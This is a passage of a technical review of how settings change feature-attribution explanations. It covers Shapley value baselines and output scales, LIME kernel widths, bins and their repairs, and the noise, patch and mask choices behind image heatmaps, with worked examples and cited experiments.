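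The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Conditioning differs because learning that $x_2 = 1$ also changes what we expect $x_1$ to be. The argument requires no knowledge of how the features affect each other in the world, since the intervention happens only inside the computer. For the same reason, a marginal score for income does not predict the effect of actually earning more, which might also change a person's debts and savings.

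Janzing and colleagues' experiments add little to this argument because they are circular. They use linear models and take the correct score of feature $j$ to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean, $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$. The marginal version comes closer to this score, but the score is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version suits a different purpose. They illustrate the use of the marginal version with a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each version's Shapley values and set up to ten of them to their averages, in ranked order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much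 further with the marginal ranking. This is almost guaranteed for a linear model, where a feature's marginal score is the amount the log-odds fall when that feature is moved to its average. The marginal ranking is still what the applicant needs, because changing a feature that the model does not use cannot alter the decision.

They argue for the conditional version using the example of a biologist who wants to find the genes behind a drug response and doesn't care about the particular model. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that keeps few features and tends to pick one from each correlated group. Ranking genes by their conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because conditional scores could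 still credit a true cause that the Lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated gene.

But the same experiment weakens this case. When the researchers replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, the marginal version achieved similar results. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Someone who wants to learn about the world may therefore do better to change the model than the explainer.

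Conditional scores may also reveal indirect discrimination. Using data on 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years without body mass index. The conditional scores still gave body mass index credit, because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. If the excluded feature were race, such a score could be a sign that the model was using substitutes for it. But Sundararajan and Najmi see a danger that an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses the protected feature itself. The auditor cannot tell which is the case from the conditional score alone. A marginal score of zero alongside it suggests a substitute, though a simple check of correlations, which Chen and colleagues also mention, would give much of the same information.

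The main objection to the marginal version is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. In the example where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, it uses the output for $(0, 1)$, which never occurs. Suppose another model matches $f = x_1$ except that it returns 2 for $(0, 1)$. The two models agree on every input that can occur, but the marginal scores change from $(\tfrac12, 0)$ to $(0, \tfrac12)$. One output that no training example constrains moves all the credit to $x_2$. The conditional scores stay at $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$.

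In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024), Rozenfeld accepts that this is a problem but considers it practical and at least partly fixable, since it comes from sparse data or a model that extrapolates badly. Rozenfeld regards the conditional version as unsound in principle. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, it gives

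$$\phi_1 = \beta_1\Big(x_1 - \frac{\rho x_2}{2}\Big) + \beta_2\,\frac{\rho x_1}{2}$$

If $\beta_1 = 0$, the first feature still gets a score of $\rho\beta_2 x_1/2$. Rozenfeld shows that the conditional scores are the average of two causal explanations, one in which $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and one in which $x_2$ causes $x_1$, and concludes that the method mistakes correlation for causation. This is a good reason not to read conditional scores as causal effects. The objection does not apply if the goal is only to measure how informative each feature is about the prediction, since that involves no causal claim.

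Conditional scores are also hard to compute. In an example from Chen and colleagues' survey of algorithms, very few people in a dataset will be exactly 5.879 feet tall, so there may be no matching cases to average. In the extreme case, where no other row shares any value with the input, knowing any one feature identifies the person, and all the features get equal scores whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi produced this result on the diabetes data by adding a tiny amount of noise. Averaging over similar rows avoids the problem, but the user must then decide how similar the rows should be, and the scores depend on that choice. The difficulty is computational as well as statistical. Marzouk and colleagues prove that when the distribution is a finite dataset, marginal scores for decision trees and linear regression take polynomial time, but conditional scores are NP-hard, which means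 that no efficient general algorithm is known.

Text can cause trouble for both versions. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) examines a classifier that labels the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Random and conditional replacement both correctly ranked "confusing" and "fun" at opposite ends, but they often misplaced "plot" and "but" because the replacement words carry sentiment of their own. The model gives "practice is fun but brief" a 0.51 probability of being negative and "plot is fun but brief" only 0.03, so restoring "plot" seems to make the review more positive. This is a single sentence, and the ranking that Lu treats as correct was selected from rankings proposed by researchers, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

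The marginal version is the better default for explaining a particular model's decision, since it separates the features the model uses from those that are only correlated with them. The 2020 study also favours it for most uses of explanations. It is weakest as a default when features are strongly correlated and the model is flexible, because the scores may then depend on the model's outputs for cases that do not exist.

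### Log-odds, probabilities and decisions

The value function also depends on which model output it uses. A logistic model adds effects in log-odds, $\eta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then converts the sum into a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\eta})$. Suppose the log-odds are −4 at a single baseline, and setting three features to their actual values changes them by +2, +7 and −3. The final log-odds are 2, and the probability rises from 0.018 to 0.881.

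| Feature | Score in log-odds | Score in probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | +0.168 |
| Second | +7 | +0.832 |
| Third | −3 | −0.137 |

The third feature outweighs the first by 3 to 2 in log-odds, but the first outweighs the third in probabilities. This happens because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so a feature's effect on the probability depends on which features were added before it. When the first feature is added last, it moves the log-odds from 0 to 2 and raises the probability by 0.381. When the third is added last, it moves the log-odds further, from 5 to 2, but lowers the probability by only 0.113.

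*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) studies this effect in logistic models and in probit models, which use the normal curve instead of the logistic curve. It assumes independent features, so the marginal and conditional versions agree and only the output scale can cause a difference. Changing the scale can change which feature is most important, and it can also change the sign of a score.

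The spread of the background data also affects the scores. Before conversion to a probability, a feature at its mean scores 0 however much it varies in the population, but in probabilities it can score above 0. For example, suppose a probit model has an intercept of 1 and two features with coefficients of 1, means of 0, and standard deviations of 2 and 1. When both features are at their means, Kumar and Chandran's formulas give them probability scores of 0.135 and 0.048, respectively. Knowing that a feature is at its mean rules out extreme values that would have pulled the expected probability towards one half, and it rules out more of them when the feature varies widely.

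A third possible output is the yes-or-no decision. Its scores jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side can get very different explanations. A bank that uses the model to estimate expected losses has reason to explain probabilities, while a rejected applicant may want to know about the decision. Few applicants think in log-odds, but a logistic model is additive on that scale, so each feature's score does not depend on the values of the others.

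### Choosing the background population

Background data represent the people a case is compared with. Suppose a linear model adds 0.1 to a risk score for each year of age and 0.05 for each unit of blood pressure, and the patient is a 75-year-old man with a blood pressure of 160. If the background data are a general population with an average age of 45 and blood pressure of 125, his age contributes 3.0 to the score and his blood pressure 1.75. If they are older men with an average age of 76 and blood pressure of 145, his age contributes −0.1 and his blood pressure 0.75. Age is therefore the main reason his risk is higher than the general population's average, but only blood pressure explains why it is higher than the average for older men.

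Users can also choose a baseline based on what the recipient of the explanation can change. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a loan rejection against a baseline that shares the applicant's age and other fixed characteristics. Those features then score zero, and the explanation divides the outcome among features the applicant could change.

A feature's score also depends on how common its value is in the background. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and each is 1 or 2. If 90% of the background population has $x_1 = 2$ but only 10% has $x_2 = 2$, then for the input $(2, 2)$, $x_1$ scores 0.1 and $x_2$ scores 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi say this violates symmetry, since the model treats the two features identically. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value contributes more to the difference from the average. Their reply is convincing if the user wants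 a comparison with that population, which the marginal version provides.

Because every background row adds calls to the model, users often replace the full dataset with a small summary. One common method, k-means, sorts the rows into clusters and keeps the centre of each. The survey by Chen and colleagues recommends it for small backgrounds because the centres cover the data well. But the model's output for an average row is generally not the average of its outputs. Suppose $f = 3x_1^2 + x_2$ and the background has five rows, in which $x_1$ is −1 twice, 0 once and 1 twice, while $x_2$ is always 0. For the input $(1, 1)$, the full background gives $x_1$ a score of 0.6 and $x_2$ a score of 1, while a single cluster centre at $(0, 0)$ gives them 3 and 1, which reverses their ranking. Sampling more feature sets would not close this gap, because the centre changes the value function and therefore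 the quantity being estimated.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how the choice of background data changes explanations on a credit dataset with ten features. They compared explanations based on 100 k-means cluster centres or 100 random rows with explanations based on all 36,000 training rows. With so few features, KernelSHAP could evaluate every feature set, which removed the error that comes from sampling them. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-background result by more than a reference level, obtained by randomly perturbing rankings, in 89% of comparisons with k-means and 6% with random rows. K-means greatly reduced the variation between runs that comes from sampling background rows, but its scores settled further from those of the full dataset.

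The output also depends on how the software treats the centres. In the setup that Hwang and colleagues used, the software rounds each coordinate of a centre to the nearest value observed for that feature, so a centre may be a combination of values that no real borrower has. KernelSHAP then weights each centre by the size of its cluster, whereas the permutation-based version of SHAP weights all centres equally, so a small cluster of unusual borrowers counts as much as a large cluster of ordinary ones. The two estimators therefore estimate different quantities even when they start from the same centres.

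## The neighbourhood in LIME

Shapley methods compare an input with a background population. LIME instead describes how a model behaves near the input, so its scores depend on what counts as near. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in 2016, and researchers have since proposed many repairs, which Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) survey in *Which LIME should I trust?*

### From perturbations to coefficients

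LIME starts by making $n$ perturbations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of the input. It perturbs an image by dividing it into segments and replacing a random selection of them with a fill colour. For tabular data, it draws new feature values. It also records a simplified version $z_i$ of each perturbation. For an image, this is a list with a 1 for each segment kept and a 0 for each segment replaced.

LIME then queries the model for each output $f(x_i)$ and gives each perturbation a weight that falls with its distance $D_i$ from the input:

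$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the kernel width. The surrogate is a linear model with coefficients $\beta$, which LIME chooses to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\Big(f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

The last term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. To keep the explanation sparse, LIME can first select a few features and fit the surrogate using only those. KernelSHAP solves the same kind of regression without the penalty, and Sarpong and Commey point out that its special weights make the coefficients Shapley values.

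This procedure does not guarantee realistic perturbations. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) added normally distributed noise to five numerical features of census records, and about 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Most people have zero for both, so the noise makes at least one of them negative in three cases out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better.

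Published kernel widths are also hard to compare because papers use different formulas. Knab and colleagues divide $D^2$ by $\sigma^2$, as above. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, divide it by $2\sigma^2$, and Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, divide it by $\sigma$. At a distance of 1, a width of 0.25 gives weights of 0.0000001, 0.0003 and 0.02 respectively. Stadler and colleagues give the software's default width for tabular data as $0.75\sqrt{d}$, which is 3.4 for 20 features. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used a width of 0.1, with only 200 perturbations per explanation.

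### A width that reverses the sign

The function $f(x) = x^3 - 3x$ falls between −1 and 1 and rises everywhere else. Suppose we explain it at $x = 0$ by fitting a line to points spread evenly over $[-h, h]$, all with equal weight. Least squares gives the slope

$$\beta = \frac{\int_{-h}^{h} x f(x)\,dx}{\int_{-h}^{h} x^2\,dx} = \frac{3h^2}{5} - 3$$

The fit can be measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the line reproduces.

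| Half-width $h$ | Slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 0.99 |
| √5 ≈ 2.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +2.4 | 0.51 |
| 5 | +12 | 0.77 |

The feature seems to lower the output at $h = 1$, raise it by the same amount at $h = 3$, and have no effect at $h = \sqrt5$. Each slope is the exact least-squares solution for its interval, so more samples would not make the slopes agree.

The neighbourhood depends on how LIME draws its perturbations as well as on the kernel, because the kernel can only weight the perturbations that have been drawn. If they come from a normal distribution around the input with standard deviation $s$, and the weights are $\exp(-x^2/2\nu^2)$, the slope for the cubic is $3v - 3$, where $v = s^2\nu^2/(s^2 + \nu^2)$. With $s = 3$, the slope changes sign at a kernel width of $\nu = 1.06$, but with $s = 1$ it is negative at every width. Two users with the same kernel width can therefore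 get opposite signs if their software draws perturbations on different scales.

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest on real German credit records with 20 features and ran LIME at two widths, the median distance between records and half that distance. Between the two widths, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. Some of these were probably so close to zero that sampling noise alone could have reversed them, and the comparison does not separate the effect of noise from that of width.

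### What tabular LIME converges to

The usual software for tables also has a setting for dividing each feature's range into bins. The default is four bins with equal numbers of training rows. For each perturbation, the software picks a random bin for every feature and then a value inside that bin. The surrogate is fitted to binary variables, with $z_j = 1$ if the perturbed value of feature $j$ is in the same bin as the input's value and $z_j = 0$ otherwise. The perturbation's weight is $\exp(-m/2\nu^2)$, where $m$ is the number of features whose bin differs from the input's.

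Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what the coefficients converge to as the number of perturbations grows. Their result assumes that the model's output is bounded and leaves out the ridge penalty, which has little effect at the default settings. It is equivalent to

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}_\pi[f(x) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[f(x) \mid z_j = 0]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over perturbations that uses the kernel weights. A coefficient is thus the average output when feature $j$ is in the input's bin, minus the average when it is elsewhere. If the model never uses the feature, the two averages are equal and the coefficient is 0. Two inputs that share all their bins get the same explanation, while two almost identical inputs on either side of a boundary can get very different ones.

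For a linear model, this difference is the model's coefficient multiplied by the gap between the mean of the input's bin and the average of the other bins' means. Suppose a feature ranges evenly from −10 to 10, its true coefficient is 1 and the input's value is 1. With four bins, the input falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose mean is 2.5. The other three means average −0.83, so LIME returns 3.33. With five bins, the input falls in the bin from −2 to 2, whose mean is 0. The other means also average 0, so LIME returns 0 whatever the true coefficient is. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a ten-feature linear model, where changing from four bins to five brought every LIME coefficient close to zero.

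They consider this a bad property, because a change of bins should not erase a feature that matters. A score of 0 is correct if the question is whether a middling value raises the output compared with other values, just as a mean baseline gives 0 to a feature at its average. But few users would read a 0 that way, and people rarely choose between four and five bins in order to answer a different question.

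The kernel width drops out of the formula for linear models. For other models it matters, because it changes which values of the remaining features the two averages cover. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a nonlinear model of wine data at many widths, 100 times each, and found a coefficient that changed sign as the width grew. In practice, coefficients vanish at very small widths, probably because of the ridge penalty. Garreau and von Luxburg write that every coefficient tends to 0 as the width does, but this cannot be true of the limit without a penalty, because it contradicts their own result for linear models.

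*Explaining the Explainer* (2020) uses a simpler analysis that measures distance between the actual feature values instead of counting differing bins. With this measure, the kernel width affects explanations even for linear models. For $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, a width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model is equally sensitive to both features. A width of 0.53 removed $x_2$ from the explanation. Whether the kernel width can hide a feature of a linear model therefore depends on how the software measures distance.

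### Small widths and distant samples

A small width can leave LIME with almost no usable data, even though it seems the natural choice for a local explanation. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows this for images. It gives the default width as 0.25 and the weight as $e^{-m/\sigma^2}$ for a perturbation with $m$ replaced segments. In an image with 20 segments, a typical perturbation replaces ten and gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Even a perturbation that replaces only one segment gets about $10^{-7}$, and only about two random perturbations in 100,000 replace one segment or none. The weighted squared errors therefore add up to almost nothing, so the ridge penalty dominates the fit and pushes the coefficients towards zero. Any ranking that remains among them depends on the random seed.

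Tan and colleagues prove that LIME comes close to its limit with on the order of $d^9\,2^{8d}\,e^{8/\sigma^2}$ samples for $d$ segments, while their own version, GLIME-Binomial, needs only on the order of $d^5 e^{4/\sigma^2}$. Both figures are upper bounds on the number of samples needed, so LIME may work with fewer. The tiny weights are better evidence, but they depend on the distance measure. Sarpong and Commey associate the original LIME kernel with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors. Using that measure in the same formula gives a perturbation that replaces half the segments a weight of about 0.25, and the problem largely disappears.

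GLIME-Binomial builds the weights into the sampling. Instead of keeping each segment with probability one half and then discounting most of the results, it keeps each segment with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and gives all the perturbations equal weight. It converges to the same coefficients as LIME, so it reduces the estimation error without changing the target quantity.

This formula also shows what the width means when features are either on or off. Without a penalty, each coefficient is the average output with the feature kept minus the average with it replaced, while each of the other features is kept with probability $p$. In the earlier example, $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each score $1 - p$ and $x_3$ scores 0.4. As the width grows from very small to very large, $p$ falls from near 1 to one half, and the scores change from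 0, 0 and 0.4, which match occlusion, to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Feature $x_3$ ranks first at widths below about 1.57 and last at widths above it.

Faster convergence does not help much if the width is unsuitable. Tan and colleagues report stable GLIME-Binomial explanations with 200 to 400 samples at a width of 0.25, where LIME was still unstable with over 2,000. But at that width $p$ is 0.9999999, so if the software follows the published formula, 400 samples of a 20-segment image will nearly always be 400 copies of the unaltered image. Fitting a model to identical copies will give the same result every time, but that result contains no information about which segments matter. Stability in repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is good.

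They also criticise where the samples lie. A perturbed image either keeps a segment or replaces it completely, so no sample differs only slightly from the original. Changing the kernel width changes the weights of these samples but cannot create closer ones. The samples all lie in the direction of the fill colour, so the fill influences a LIME explanation much as the baseline influences Integrated Gradients.

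### Local fit against stability

Visani and colleagues treat the choice of width as a trade-off between fit and stability. They fitted a polynomial to a small dataset with one feature and ran LIME repeatedly at different widths. As the width grew, $R^2$ fell, because a straight line fits a curve poorly over a wide range. Stability, measured with an index of how well the coefficients from repeated runs agree, rose. They attribute this to a slope being harder to estimate when the points lie close together. This explanation is incomplete, because the line's errors also shrink in a narrow neighbourhood if the model is smooth. With many features, however, so few samples fall near the input that narrow fits can still be unstable.

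In OptiLIME, the user sets a target $R^2$ and the algorithm searches for the largest width that reaches it. Visani and colleagues set the target at 0.9 and used 20 random trials followed by 40 guided ones. They also advise against the ridge penalty. Statisticians use it to cope with noisy data, but LIME's data are the model's outputs and contain no noise.

The method relies on $R^2$ falling steadily as the width grows, but for the cubic, $R^2$ drops to 0 at $h = \sqrt5$ and then climbs towards 0.84. A target of 0.9 works well, giving $h = 1.47$ and a slope of −1.7. A target of 0.8, however, is met both at $h = 1.63$, where the slope is −1.4, and at $h = 6.27$, where it is +20.6. The search has no criterion for choosing between these widths, and a rule that takes the largest would give the less local answer.

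OptiLIME chooses a separate width for each input, which also makes explanations of different inputs harder to compare. Visani and colleagues applied it to a model of mortality risk and found that an extra year of age added 3.56 points for a 65-year-old but 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The two explanations used different widths, so the gap may partly reflect the difference in neighbourhood size.

A surrogate can fit the model well on average but poorly near the input it explains. In an experiment with two features, Burger measured the mean squared error between the surrogates' predictions and the model's probabilities. It was 0.109 close to the explained inputs and 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. The larger errors close to the inputs had little effect on the overall figure because only 4.3% of the test points were there.

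A good fit also does not single out one explanation. Burger explained 250 predictions of a random forest on census data, using real nearby records as perturbations. Shuffling every column of these records, which breaks the links between features, hardly changed the error on held-out neighbours (0.0066 instead of 0.0064). It changed the top feature in 20% of cases, while drawing a second sample of intact records changed it in 8%. With LIME's own sampling, the top feature differed in 90% of cases and the error rose to 0.017, though that comparison changed several things at once. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) also found that LIME's $R^2$ stayed almost constant while its attributions changed. A user who tunes LIME for fit alone may therefore have no way to choose between explanations with different top features.

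### What the repairs remove and add

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, stabilise the coefficients with prior knowledge. In the simplest case of one standardised feature and equal weights $w$, their estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\mu_0 + \frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\hat\beta_{\text{LIME}}$$

where $\mu_0$ is the coefficient expected in advance, $\lambda$ is the confidence in it, and $\alpha$ is the precision of the new samples. The expected value can come from explanations of similar inputs or from another explainer. It does not vary with the random seed or the kernel width, so mixing it in dampens both effects. If the prior expects a slope of 1 for the cubic and counts as much as the samples, the slopes of −2.4 and +2.4 become −0.7 and +1.7. They are closer together, but the sign still reverses. A narrower kernel also lowers $w$,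 which shifts the estimate towards the prior. At very small widths, BayLIME may be stable mainly because it repeats what the user told it.

GLIME also has a version, GLIME-Gauss, that adds normally distributed noise to the input and so needs no fill colour. Its coefficients describe sensitivity to small changes instead of the effect of removing a segment. Users can replace the normal distribution with another, but they must choose its scale. Tan and colleagues found that the surrogates fitted best at distances larger than the scale they had set.

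Stadler and colleagues' Green LIME replaces random sampling with a method from experimental design. It finds the points that determine the surrogate's coefficients most precisely, then adds slightly shifted copies to reach the desired number of samples. They compared it with LIME on Visani and colleagues' one-feature example, using only ten samples per explanation and 100 runs for each of 11 inputs. Green LIME matched the model better for almost every input. However, it assumes a suitable kernel width, and the experiment took its widths from OptiLIME's search. That search runs LIME many times, which uses up much of the computation saved by taking fewer samples.

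Using designed points can also change the explanation. With one feature, the design has two points, equally spaced on either side of the input. For the cubic, points at −2 and 2 give a slope of +1, whereas samples spread evenly between −2 and 2 give −0.6.

| Repair | What it removes | What the user must now set | Is a width or scale still needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptiLIME | Choosing the kernel width by hand | The required $R^2$ and a search budget | Yes, but the search finds it |
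| BayLIME | A fixed ridge penalty towards zero | The prior coefficients and confidence in them, unless fitted from the samples | Yes |
| GLIME-Binomial | The separate weighting step | Nothing new | Yes, inside the sampling probability |
| GLIME-Gauss | The fill colour and the weighting step | The noise distribution | Yes, as the scale of the noise |
| Green LIME | Most random sampling, and the ridge penalty | The candidate points and the size of the shifts | Yes |

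Other variants replace the straight line. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) fits a surrogate that can curve, and reports consistently lower error than LIME at the default width. For the cubic, such a surrogate could show that the output falls near 0 and rises further out, but the user would have to read a curve instead of a single score.

Someone who wants to keep the single score can plot each coefficient over a range of widths, as Garreau and von Luxburg did for the wine model. If a coefficient's sign stays the same at every width that makes sense for the question, the choice of width matters little. If the sign reverses, as it does for the cubic, the explanation should include the width.

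## Smoothing, patch size and propagation rules in image heatmaps

Plain gradient heatmaps of image classifiers are usually speckled and hard to read. SmoothGrad, introduced in 2017, averages the gradient over $N$ copies of the image with random noise added to each:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_n), \qquad \varepsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood that SmoothGrad describes, much as the kernel width does in LIME.

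### Noise level and number of copies

*Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that as the number of noisy copies $N$ grows, the heatmap approaches the gradient averaged over a normal distribution of width $\sigma$. The noise level therefore determines what the heatmap estimates, and the number of copies affects only the estimation error. For the cubic $f(x) = x^3 - 3x$ at $x = 0$, the averaged gradient is $3\sigma^2 - 3$, which is −2.25 at $\sigma = 0.5$, zero at $\sigma = 1$ and +3.75 at $\sigma = 1.5$. At $\sigma = 1$, the standard error falls from 0.6 with 50 copies to 0.15 with 800, but the estimate still converges to zero rather than to the unsmoothed gradient of −3.

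The usual advice has hardly changed since 2017. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses about 50 copies and noise at 5% to 20% of the pixel value range. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a heatmap of a dog settled at around 50 to 70 copies, though specks remained on the dog's face even at 100.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining specks to impossible pixel values. With noise at 20% of the range, 12.6% of the noisy pixels in 1,000 ImageNet images fell outside the allowed range. This figure doesn't measure how much those values degrade the heatmap. Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, so that at most about 5% of its noisy values are impossible. A pixel already at either end of the range, such as a fully black one, gets no noise. Instead of setting $\sigma$, the user chooses the permitted share of impossible values, and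 a smaller share leaves more of the original speckle.

A noise level that suits one model may not suit another. *DAVE* (2026) tested two vision transformers, which are networks that split an image into patches and use attention to relate them. The same noise changed the predictions of ViT-B/16 more than those of DeiT-III, so a neighbourhood that is small for one model may be large for the other.

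### Patch size in occlusion

In sliding-patch occlusion, a grey or black square moves across the image. The user chooses the square's width and the stride, the distance between positions.

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), a study of how sensitive attribution methods are to their settings, tested patch size with a tennis ball on a black background. The ball was either 19 or 84 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. For the larger ball, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank heatmaps. Even the 29-pixel patch hides only about 15% of that ball, and the classifier can still recognise it from the rest. Occlusion missed $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the earlier example $\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$ for the same reason.

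For the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. This happens because a 53-pixel patch covers the whole 19-pixel ball at 35 positions in each direction and touches it at 71, so the heatmap shows a blob between 35 and 71 pixels wide. A suitable patch size depends on the size of the object, which the user may not know. In one photograph of a large white fence, even a 53-pixel patch barely changed the prediction.

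The same problem affects medical images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that large masks on tissue slides may remove several features at once, while small ones amplify noise. Solid-colour masks also create textures that real tissue never has.

### Learned masks

Meaningful Perturbation avoids a fixed patch by searching for a small region whose blurring removes the prediction. It learns a mask $m$ with a value between 0 (leave the pixel alone) and 1 (blur it fully):

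$$m^* = \arg\min_m\ \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 + f\big(x \odot (1-m) + x_{\text{blur}} \odot m\big)$$

The mask is the heatmap. The first term keeps it small, and the second lowers the class probability. The full version also penalises ragged masks and averages over small shifts of the image.

The blur radius changes the quantity being estimated, because it determines what replaces the hidden pixels. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, a larger radius made heatmaps more scattered for an ordinary classifier but smoother and more compact for one trained to resist small malicious changes to pixels.

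The number of iterations and the starting mask can affect the final mask, because the search may not settle on one answer. For a photograph of a couch, the ordinary classifier's mask was stable at iterations 209, 379 and 409 but noisy at 289, 309, 319 and 449. By default, the search stops at iteration 300. The original starting mask is a circle that already suppresses the class. This favours objects in the middle of the picture, so many users start from a random mask instead, which makes their result depend on the random seed as well.

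### The 2020 sensitivity study

Bansal and colleagues examined these settings together on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. They used two standard convolutional networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and an adversarially trained version of each, meaning one trained on images altered to mislead it. All four models classified every photograph correctly. The researchers changed one setting at a time and compared each new heatmap with the one from a reference setting. Average structural similarity was as follows, where 1 means identical heatmaps:

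| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | ResNet-50, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad copies, 50 to 800 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Patch width, 52 to 54 pixels | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Patch width, 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LIME random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation random seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

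On the standard models, rerunning LIME with a new seed changed the heatmap more, on average, than changing the patch size from the reference 29 pixels to 5, 17, 41 or 53 pixels.

They also scored each heatmap with insertion and deletion tests and by how well it located the main object. Changing the patch width by one pixel hardly altered the insertion scores but changed the localisation scores considerably. Their standard deviation was 0.093 around a mean of 0.352 for GoogLeNet and 0.118 around 0.465 for ResNet-50. That is about a quarter of the mean, although the paper reports roughly 10%. Part of the change may come from the grid of patch positions. With a stride of 3, patches of 52 and 53 pixels give 58 positions per side, while a patch of 54 gives 57. The software stretches either grid to the size of the image.

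In the study, changing the number of segments into which LIME divides the image caused 130.5 times as much variation in insertion scores as changing its seed. This ratio compares averages over the whole dataset, in which random errors from different images largely cancel out. On a single image, a new seed moved the insertion score by about 0.04. If the errors are independent, averaging over 1,735 images divides this by about 42, leaving 0.001. The number of segments would then move the average by about 0.13, which is three times the seed's effect on one image. The segment count still matters more, but a stable average score is not evidence that individual explanations are stable. This matters to a patient or loan applicant, who receives one explanation, in which the seed's effect is not averaged out.

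By the same comparison of averages, changing the number of iterations in Meaningful Perturbation produced 74 times as much variation as changing the seed, and changing the blur radius produced 16.6 times as much.

On average across methods and scores, heatmap accuracy scores varied 2.4 times less on the adversarially trained models. Variation in SmoothGrad's insertion scores fell more than fourfold, but LIME's stayed about the same. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these models learned to withstand small changes to pixels but not the loss of whole segments. Adversarial training also reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 56%, so it is a poor remedy for someone who has to explain an existing model.

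Smoothing can also hide differences between models. As the number of SmoothGrad copies rose from 0 to 800, the standard ResNet-50's heatmaps became up to 1.4 times more similar to the plain gradients of its adversarially trained counterpart. Guided Backpropagation, which lets only positive signals flow backwards through the network, raised the similarity from 0.239 to 0.377. Bansal and colleagues warn that this may mislead users. Some increase is natural, since speckle lowers the similarity between any two heatmaps and both models may rely on the same parts of a photograph. But speckle also reflects how strongly a model reacts to tiny pixel changes, and the two models differ in this respect. Someone who sees only the smoothed heatmaps could wrongly conclude that the models are equally robust.

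### Newer vision models

GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 date from the mid-2010s, and later benchmarks use transformers. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The datasets were ImageNet and ten collections of medical images. Across all the datasets, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50 but second from last on ViT-Base.

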